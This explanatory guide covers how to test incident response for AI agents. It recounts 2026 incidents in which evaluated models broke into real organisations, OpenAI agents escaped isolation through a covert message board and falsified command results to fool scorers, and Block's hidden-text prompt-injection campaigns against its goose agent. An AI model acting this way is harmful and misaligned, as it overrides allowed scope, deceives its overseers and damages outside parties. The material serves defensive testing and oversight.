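| An action reaches a system outside the agreed scope | Stop, and tell the system's owner |
| The control team cannot match an alert to the log | Pause, and investigate a possible real attack |
| A service that customers use slows down or fails | Pause, and restore the service |
| Real personal data leaves the company | Stop, and have the privacy officer decide whom to notify |
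| The action log stops recording | Pause until it works |
| Nobody on the control team can be reached | Pause until someone can |

The red team can avoid most problems with personal data by never collecting any. To prove it reached a customer database, it only has to read one planted record. It may still see real data by accident, in an agent's prompts or on an analyst's screen, and the European regulation requires testers to collect, store and dispose of such data securely. An AI red team can also leak data outside the organisation if another company runs its model, because the model has to receive whatever the team finds to decide what to do next.

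Clean-up includes deleting stolen passwords and keys, telling the firm which accounts the testers compromised, shutting down their control channel and removing their malware. The regulation also calls for "scope and date kill switches", which stop the testers' software from running on the wrong machine or after the test has ended. It covers backups too, because restoring one made during the test could bring the malware back. Careless clean-up can leave a way in for the next attacker. In CISA's 2024 case, the red team entered through a web shell that an earlier assessment had left behind.

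AI deployments have more places to clean. An agent may have saved part of the hidden instruction in its long-term memory, and the company's search system may still hold a copy of the poisoned document after someone deletes the original. The red team should search both places for the text it planted, then run the agent again and check that it behaves normally.

### How evaluations reached real companies in 2026

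The AI-driven tests that went wrong in 2026 measured how well new models could attack fictional companies, and no defenders took part. The tests are still the best public evidence of what can happen when an AI system plays the attacker, and of how long the people in charge can fail to notice that something has gone wrong.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network, in a test environment built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look.

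In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, it attacked the real website and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Irregular says it normally checks whether a fictional name is already in use, but missed this one because the site was not widely known.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It found all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything either. The only timely response came from a public software registry, whose automatic security systems removed a malicious package that one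 of the models had published. The package had been available for about an hour and had run on 15 real systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case on 9 September. It had taken place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The July review had used an AI agent to search for runs with internet access, and the agent had missed some. The company noticed the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

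Meta disclosed a similar case in the week after Anthropic's announcement. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson traced the Meta incident to the same test environment problem that Anthropic had described.

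Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by Irregular in May. Irregular informed Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), but Google confirmed the breaches publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew and saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage. One of the breaches again involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one.

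| Case | Breach | Developer found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September |

Irregular and Anthropic differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular attributes the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Disabling one scenario would fix the problem as Irregular describes it but would leave the others in Anthropic's account open to the internet.

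### Why nobody noticed

Irregular gives two reasons why it did not detect the problem from its logs. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Hacking tests also fill the logs with hacking activity, so ordinary security tools flag almost everything.

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Its first count was six bad runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read a random 1% of them would have had about a 6% chance of seeing even one of the six:

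1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

To get an even chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 11% of the transcripts, or more than 15,000.

A check on destinations avoids both difficulties. In an environment that should have no internet access, the first connection to an outside address is enough to raise an alert, whatever the model is doing. Few legitimate connections would trigger the alert, so it would rarely be false. In Anthropic's four incidents, it would also have left time to act, because the runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

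### Scope that the environment enforces

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. One model had stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it mostly carried on attacking. Google emphasised that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but a control team shouldn't rely on models stopping by themselves as a safeguard.

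During a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) summarises the reviews that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. When the institute investigated, the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. A control team can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a different model, but a written instruction won't restrain every model.

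Instructions do help in some cases. Anthropic found that another of its models, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet". The earlier prompt had instead made a factual claim, and because the claim was false, the model had a reason to treat everything it reached as simulated.

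The technical rules can be drawn from these failures, and most of them appear in Anthropic's list for its partners:

| Rule | Failure it would address |
|---|---|
| Block every outside connection except those on a short list | The environments were open to the internet |
| Test the block from inside before every run | Neither company knew about the open connection |
| Check before every run that no real organisation uses a fictional name | Models attacked a real company with the target's name |
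| Confirm that the task can be completed within the scope | Models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach the target |
| Give a live monitor the scope and the power to end the run | Reviewers saw only a sample of transcripts, after the event |
| Keep one complete list of runs | The July review missed a set of runs |

The monitor should judge an action by its destination rather than by the attacker's explanation. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of the incidents. One kind, which looked for sabotage and recklessness in the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. The company's new live monitors, which block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour.

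Unlike an evaluation, an exercise on a live deployment can't run in a sealed environment, because the coding agent has to download software from public sites to do its normal work and the attack requires it to contact the red team's server. The company can still put the red team's own AI system behind a gateway that allows connections only to the company's systems and that server. It has less control over the agent under attack, which may improvise after reading the hidden instructions. If it does, the planted credential and the worthless repository limit the damage.

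Government guidance has begun to cover these tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reported that the institute was resuming most of its evaluations after pausing its highest-risk cyber tests. The institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

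On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include infrastructure discarded after one use, a monitored gateway that allows only listed connections, and a way to stop agents quickly. Testers should build these controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

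The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes anything an agent does because of prompt injection, since they count such actions as instructed. If an attack on the coding agent got out of control, it would therefore probably fall under ordinary incident procedures. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices were not written for the outside organisations that agents have broken into. It also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but not the identity system. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission would matter in a live exercise. If the coding agent used a stolen credential on a service that the gateway permits, the destination would look normal,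 and the control team would need the identity records to see that the test had exceeded its scope.

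## Testing the response, from alert to containment and notice

After a correct alert, the defenders still have to judge how serious the incident is, stop the agent, revoke its access, save the evidence and tell anyone affected. An exercise should make them do all of this.

The most detailed public evidence on response comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Because this was a real incident rather than a designed test, nobody had set success criteria in advance. Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied how the agents behaved, on behalf of METR and with help from the research organisation Redwood Research. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded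 the company's response from the investigation.

### One intrusion and two defenders

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplies software packages. They turned the service into a message board. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

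| Date (UTC) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert fires, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | |
| 5 July | Responders find the package service compromised, take it offline and revoke credentials | |
| 7–8 July | Cyber evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again | |
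| 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
| 13 July | | The security team cuts off the agents |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert fires, and responders start to stop the runs | |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises its agents' likely role | The company confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials |
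| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

Accounts of the incident give different start dates because they count different events. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the earliest relevant activity to 8 May, but OpenAI's own table of events has agents writing an unexpected file to the package service on 20 April. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were then still working through other parties' systems. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 on 11 July. That is the fairest starting point for timing Hugging Face's defenders.

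The end date also needs checking. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read support this. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July, which was the day of the announcement. The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction came at 14:14 on 13 July, so the agents were inside for nearly 58 hours.

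Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first leak. Once the agents could run commands on one machine, they gained administrative access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The damage to customers was still small. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests they were taking.

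### What to demand after an alert

The table applies the response steps to the coding agent from the earlier examples. The red team can test most of these steps with the planted credential and repository.

| Step | Action to demand | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decide whether the agent was allowed to do what it did | The analyst closes the alert on learning that it was the company's own agent |
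| Stopping | The person on call stops the agent without a meeting | Nobody knows who may decide, or new tasks keep starting |
| Credentials | Revoke every credential that the agent held or could have copied | The red team's copy still works |
| Tools | Disable one tool and leave the others running | The agent gets the same result through another tool |
| Memory | Copy the agent's memory, then remove the planted instruction | The agent follows the instruction again |
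| Evidence | Produce records that the agent could not have changed | Investigators miss actions in the red team's log |
| Notice | Draft the notices and reach a named person at each affected organisation | Nobody can say who is affected or when a report is due |

### Alerts that did not stop the work

One team at OpenAI had seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance in early July.

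The 27 June alert is the most useful one for designing a test because responders had a record, an alert and a correct explanation, and still made the wrong decision. A monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but scanning is normal in a hacking test, and the staff may have felt that finding the cause had settled the matter.

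A control team can recreate this problem with the coding agent. During a task that a developer has approved, the agent reads a credential that the task doesn't require. The analyst will soon find out that the company's own agent read it. The test measures whether the analyst then asks if the agent had a legitimate reason to do so.

Testing whether staff connect several weak signals is harder. Someone at OpenAI learned of each of the late-May sighting, the June alert and the July outage, but nobody connected them in time. To test for this, the control team could give one odd event to the product team, another to the SOC a week later, and a third to the engineers who run the virtual machines. If each team closes its own ticket without linking it to the others, the exercise has found a gap that a single afternoon of testing would miss.

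Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says that connecting the signals revealed the compromise. Second-hand accounts of the company's later timeline describe what went wrong before that. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but the alerts didn't receive a high enough priority. TechTrenches writes that the system connected the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team. The accounts disagree about whether the software connected the signals during the attack, but in both, the warning didn't reach a person with enough urgency.

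The agents' failed attempts also made the successful ones harder to see. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path "was hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". A red team that sends a single attack with no failed attempts is therefore easier to detect than these agents were. It could add a few hundred harmless failures to test whether analysts still find the successful attack.

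The day of the week also matters, because an exercise held only in office hours would not test the response to a weekend alert. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, though three alerts are too few to show that weekend staffing caused the delays.

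### Who may stop an agent

OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clearer rules on who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify others and approve a restart. An exercise can test whether the people named in the rules use that authority at night and with incomplete evidence.

OpenAI has also added monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was still building the system that would end a run when nobody answers the page, although CyberScoop describes the pause as automatic.

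This rule would have required the responders on 27 June to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because the agents were scanning the network.

On 19 July, an alert fired at 12:03, but responders did not begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If the new rule had applied to that alert, and the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

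OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its ability to find this kind of behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and on 27 June people who had already investigated the activity let it continue. An unannounced exercise with a different kind of misbehaviour would provide better evidence.

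Stopping the coding agent by default disrupts developers' work. If three alerts a week remained unresolved after 30 minutes and each pause lasted two hours, developers would be without the agent for six hours a week and would soon press for a weaker rule. An attacker could also set off alerts deliberately to put the agent out of service. The company can limit the downtime by letting responders stop a single task or tool first, provided they can show the problem hasn't spread.

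The control team should measure how long the shutdown takes, from when responders are first paged until no affected task is running and no new one can start. This requires a complete list of what is running. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads for the research models involved, but on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had since identified. The control team could start an extra instance of the coding agent under an unusual name and see whether the responders find it.

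### Revoking credentials, disabling tools and clearing memory

Revoking a credential should be easy to test, since the red team can try to use its copy afterwards. It should also try any session that was already open, because some systems let an existing session continue after the password changes. Response time is measured to the point when these attempts fail, rather than when an engineer closes the ticket.

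At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential for the package service, so revoking it would interrupt all of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. The agents later stole a signing key, a secret that the service uses to issue valid credentials, so revoking individual credentials was no longer enough. The control team should ask for a list of the keys that could create new credentials and check that the responders replace them too. On 20 July, OpenAI also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

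Some credentials belong to other organisations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, but only Hugging Face could revoke them. In an exercise, testers can plant a credential from a willing supplier and time how long the company takes to reach someone at the supplier who can revoke it.

A disabled tool needs a follow-up test because an agent may find another way to do the same thing. At 01:16 on 6 July, OpenAI brought online a rebuilt package service that blocked some of the routes agents had abused. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that afternoon. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. Anyone who had repeated only the old attack on 6 July could have concluded that the repair worked.

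After the responders contain the coding agent, the red team should have perhaps a day to try to reach the same goal by any method within the agreed scope. If it succeeds, the company has blocked one route but left the agent's underlying access in place. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from that research environment, which is a more reliable fix if the work can continue without the service.

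The responders also have to clear the agent's long-term memory, where a hidden instruction can survive after they replace the credentials. To test this safely, the red team can plant a harmless instruction with a visible result, such as adding a particular comment to every file the agent edits. After the responders remove it, several people give the agent new tasks, because some agents keep separate memories for each user. If the comment appears again, a copy of the instruction has survived.

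The July incident had no poisoned memory of this exact kind, but material left in shared storage had a similar effect. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI deleted the first message board after the 4 July outage and that agents had built a new one by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to regain administrator access.

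Deleting files can't remove what a model has learned in training. Some of the agents in July used a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was available, and OpenAI found signs that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. The company later stopped using that model and locked away its weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Most companies that buy an agent never train it, so a clean copy of its memory and settings should be enough for them. A company that trains its agent on past sessions should check whether the training data includes the attack.

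### Evidence that the agent could not change

Responders should copy the agent's memory, logs and temporary files before cleaning anything. In an exercise, the control team can ask for this evidence a day after containment and compare it with the red team's log. Routine operations can also destroy evidence. Wijk and colleagues note that restarting an agent's container, the isolated space it runs in, could erase recent activity from its transcript.

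The agents in July also altered some of their records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, that the recorded result of a command was false. The alterations they saw were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but the researchers couldn't rule out larger ones they had missed. The alterations were apparently meant to deceive the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators.

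OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found, which is that the transcripts they received contained false results. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or may have missed these cases. Either way, an investigator shouldn't rely on a single record of what an agent did.

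For the coding agent, the company could keep a network log and a record of process starts on machines that the agent can't reach. The control team can alter one entry in a copy of the agent's log and give the investigators that copy along with the other two records. If the investigators report the altered entry as fact, they haven't compared the records. This test takes little effort because it doesn't require a live attack.

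Hugging Face's reconstruction depended partly on luck. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agent's logs from the outside machine it had used as a base. They matched these with the company's own records and recovered about 17,600 actions. Few victims can expect to obtain the attacker's logs. A realistic exercise should therefore have investigators finish their account using only the company's records before they compare it with the red team's log.

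A company may need evidence to answer legal demands long after the technical work has ended. According to The Next Web, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena. A company that keeps full prompts for only a few days needs a way to suspend deletion, and the exercise should test it.

### When the analysis tool refuses

Hugging Face had thousands of actions to reconstruct, so it first tried using leading AI models through their providers' commercial services. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

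Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers' data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and check such a model before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

A rehearsal could have exposed the refusals in an afternoon. The company can take files from an earlier red-team exercise, replace the real credentials with false ones and submit them to the model that its investigators plan to use. Harmless sample logs are not enough because they may not trigger the filters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attacker material.

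Some companies might prefer to ask their provider for an exception. This could give them a stronger model than they can run themselves, since a small company may not have the hardware for a large one. But approval could take longer than the attack, and SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a course on testing AI systems, argues that only a tested model counts as a fallback. It makes sense to request the exception in advance and test both the provider's model and the company's own on the same files.

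The test should also measure how accurate the AI analysis is. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, but still had to give much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search for altered transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. With the red team's log as an answer key, the control team can count how many of the red team's actions the model finds and how many it reports that never happened. The test should include some misleading material, since SANS describes Hugging Face's records as full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software.

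### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after it cut off the agents, before it knew whether they had reached customer data. It told users what it had found so far, advised them to replace their access tokens and promised to contact anyone affected. An exercise can require responders to draft a first notice like this within a day of containment. The draft should separate what the company knows from what it is still checking, and include steps users can take.

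The contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face shows that a notice can fail to reveal what happened. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether its data was affected, neither company had yet recognised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Three days later, OpenAI asked for help with the stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI's name for its package service had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. If the companies had exchanged technical details on 17 July, they might have made the connection then, although it isn't clear how much each had found by that date.

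Two companies can rehearse this exchange together. Each receives half of the evidence from a simulated attack, and the control team times how long the companies take to realise they are investigating the same event. Each company's lawyers should take part, because they may be the ones who decide which details it can share.

The law sets deadlines for reporting some AI incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, sets deadlines for developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to the EU's AI Office.

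| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after awareness |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
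| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days after awareness |

Under the EU code, awareness means knowing that the developer's model was involved. For the July incident, a five-day period starting on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its agents' role, would have ended on 25 July. If the period had started with the alert of 27 June, it would have ended before the intrusion began. A company should decide before an incident who determines the date of discovery, and the exercise should require that person to choose a date and explain the choice.

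It's also unclear whether either rule covers an incident like this one. SB 53's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Next Web points out that the EU AI Act's reporting duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the main model involved. The duties might still have applied through GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI sells.

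A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long discovery takes. In a case involving a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, the access took place on 18 June, discovery came in August and notice followed on 10 September, 84 days after the access. At least 44 of those days passed before discovery, and between 10 and 40 after it. Notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day limit only if discovery came on 26 August or later, and it would have missed a five-day limit whatever the date in August. The two AI rules concern developers' reports to public authorities, so they don't determine whether this notice was legally late. An exercise should report the time to notice from both access and discovery, because the people affected are exposed before and after discovery.

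### What a tabletop exercise can test

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. A facilitator reveals new facts as they talk, and the participants explain what they would do. The exercise needs no attack or test system, and it can include lawyers, press officers, suppliers and senior managers who would not take part in a technical exercise.

CISA used this method to prepare its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies and governments can voluntarily share information about attacks and weaknesses in AI systems. CISA's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, held two tabletop exercises for the playbook in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in June, and the AI company Scale AI hosted the second in September. In total, about 150 specialists from government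 and industry took part. Discussion suits this purpose well because the main questions are who needs which information and whom to call.

It could also have exposed some of OpenAI's problems. A facilitator might have asked who could stop an evaluation in which agents were sending each other messages, and who else needed to know. If participants had given different answers, the company would have discovered the confusion within an hour.

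Talking can't show whether the chosen action works or how long it takes. A company can therefore follow each important answer with a short live check:

| Question in the discussion | Live check afterwards |
|---|---|
| Who can stop the agent on a Sunday? | Page that person on a Sunday and time the stop |
| How would we revoke its credential? | Revoke a test credential, then try to use a copy |
| Which model would help us read the logs? | Give it files from an old exercise and record any refusals |
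| Whom would we contact at the model provider? | Send that person a message marked as a test |
| Could we show which files left the company? | Copy out a planted file and ask for the records |

Tabletop exercises are weakest on triage because the participants, as in a purple-team exercise, already know that the alert matters. The responders on 27 June didn't know that. If a facilitator had described the run to them as the opening of an attack, they would probably have voted to stop it. Facilitators can reduce this problem by including a few harmless cases where stopping the agent would be wrong, but only an unannounced exercise tests triage under normal working conditions.

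## A worked case: Block's exercise against its own AI agent

Operation Pale Fire is the fullest published account of a company attacking its own AI agent while its defenders were on duty. Block, a financial technology firm, targeted goose, an open-source agent it developed to write and debug code and carry out other tasks. The agent can run commands on the user's laptop, and it connects to outside services such as calendars through extensions.

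Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes the operation as an attempt to find out how attackers could use goose to compromise Block's employees. Block's offensive security team carried out the attack, and its Detection and Response Team (DART) had to catch it. To give DART a realistic test, the red team asked the company's threat intelligence staff which malware they were seeing in real attacks. It then built a payload that imitated a common infostealer, a program that collects data such as passwords from a machine and sends it to the attacker.

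### When it took place

Block gives no date for the test, and other accounts differ by more than a year. qualixar's *Operation Pale Fire* puts it in January 2026. That is almost certainly too late, because CISO Platform's *CISO Red-Teams the AI Tools to Protect the Company* links to a Register article about Block's work from 12 January 2026. A January test would have left less than two weeks for three campaigns, the repairs and the publicity.

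Sources disagree about whether Block ran the exercise before or after it released goose to the public. ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, a summary of a talk by Block's team, dates the exercise to autumn 2024, before the release. A summary of another talk, by Peedikayil and HS (2026), *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, also places it before the release. But ZenML lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models employees were using, and Anthropic did not release that model until February 2025. Goose was already public by then, as its blog had introduced it on 28 January 2025. Block's own report also treats goose as already released. In the last campaign, the red team contacted goose's developers through public channels about a bug, which would have been odd if nobody outside Block could use the program.

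Other clues suggest that the exercise took place in the spring or summer of 2025. The red team hid text using a method that a security blog had just described. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* (2025) fits that description, though the blog had covered related methods before. The later campaigns relied on recipes, goose's shareable workflows, which goose's *Recipe for Success* (2025) presented on 6 May, but Block's employees may have had them earlier. The results therefore probably describe an agent and models that were more than a year old by autumn 2026.

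### The calendar campaign

The red team looked through the extensions Block's employees commonly used for one that would bring outside text into the model's input, and chose Google Calendar. An outsider could place an event on an employee's calendar, and goose would read the event's description when the employee asked what was on that day. The team added text to the description that the model could read but a person viewing the event could not see. This text instructed the agent to run a command that would fetch the infostealer from the team's server.

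The team sent its invitations at 8 a.m. for a meeting at 9 and urged people to ask goose about their calendar. After about 50 invitations, it hit Google's limit on invitations from outside an organisation. The limit hadn't come up in rehearsal because it doesn't apply to internal invitations. The team continued at 50 a day, but after about five days and roughly 250 invitations, its server had received no successful requests.

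Block doesn't report, and may not know, how many recipients asked goose about their calendar on the right morning, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate or conclude that goose resisted 250 attacks.

Several problems had weakened the attack. Block let employees choose from many models, and according to ZenML the team had tuned its instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so people who used Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4 were largely unaffected. The team had rehearsed on calendars with two or three entries, while a real employee's calendar typically had eight to ten, and the extra text made the hidden instructions less effective. A major update to the calendar extension during the campaign caused further problems. According to Block, the new version often fetched the wrong dates and missed the poisoned event. ZenML gives a different but compatible explanation, that the update filled the model's input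 with so much text that the agent was less likely to go on to the next step.

### The staged meeting

The team then turned to recipes, which package instructions and settings so that a colleague can repeat a task. Because goose added a recipe's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that carry more weight with a model than ordinary input, the agent was more likely to follow hidden text in a recipe. The team sent new invitations that linked to a poisoned recipe and included a video call to look legitimate.

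According to ZenML, the red team was unprepared the first time employees joined a call, so it made a slide deck about recipes for a later one. The team ran that call like an internal training session and walked people through running the recipe. Several requests reached the team's server, but the infostealer never ran because a typo had broken the instructions.

ZenML adds that goose had corrected the error by itself in rehearsal, so the team did not know about it. Because agents vary from run to run, a red team has to check its instructions and payload separately from the agent, even after a successful rehearsal.

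### The bug report

While the invitations continued, the red team approached goose's developers directly. It claimed to have found a bug in how recipes handled Arabic text, which runs from right to left. One member of the team knew the subject well enough to make the report convincing. A developer ran the recipe to investigate, and the infostealer started on the developer's laptop.

This was the only campaign in which the payload ran, so the operation produced one observation of how DART responds to it.

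### What the defenders caught

Monitoring systems flagged unusual behaviour shortly after the last campaign began. DART isolated the affected environment, and the two teams together traced the attack from the agent's prompt to the activity on the laptop. According to ZenML, the infostealer's suspicious behaviour triggered the alerts, and the defenders contacted the red team through Block's procedure for telling tests from real attacks. The red team confirmed that the activity was its own.

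Block describes the response as quick, while ZenML writes that existing controls "eventually detected" the payload. They may be measuring from different moments. The time to detect could be a few minutes measured from when the developer's agent read the recipe, but it is at least five days, and probably much longer, measured from the first calendar invitation. Block mentions no alert or employee report during the first two campaigns, although about 250 invitations with hidden instructions had gone out and people had run a poisoned recipe on a call with strangers. DART may have noticed something that Block left out of its report. If it didn't, it missed several chances to discover the attack before any malware ran.

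The infostealer was also the most conventional part of the attack. The red team had copied its behaviour from common malware, which is what security software looks for. The alert is therefore much better evidence that Block can detect infostealers than that it can detect a manipulated agent. An attacker might not need malware. Block's team audited goose's extensions and found one that let the agent share Google Docs with people outside the company. The rules that caught the infostealer would probably miss that kind of theft.

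### The gap between the agent and the laptop

Block concluded that it needed to see more of how AI agents interact with host systems and developers' workflows. As with the coding agent, an analyst has to match the agent's records with the laptop's to show that hidden text, not the developer, started the download.

Each event can also look harmless on its own. In *When AI Stops Answering and Starts Acting*, Yu reports from red-teaming other agents that some sessions are attacks as a whole even though every step complies with policy. At Block, a developer opened a recipe, the agent used its command tool, and the laptop fetched a file, each of which could happen on a normal working day.

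Block says it has since strengthened its telemetry, improved how it correlates agent behaviour with system events, and added steps for AI incidents to its response procedures. It doesn't explain how the correlation works or give any measure of the improvement.

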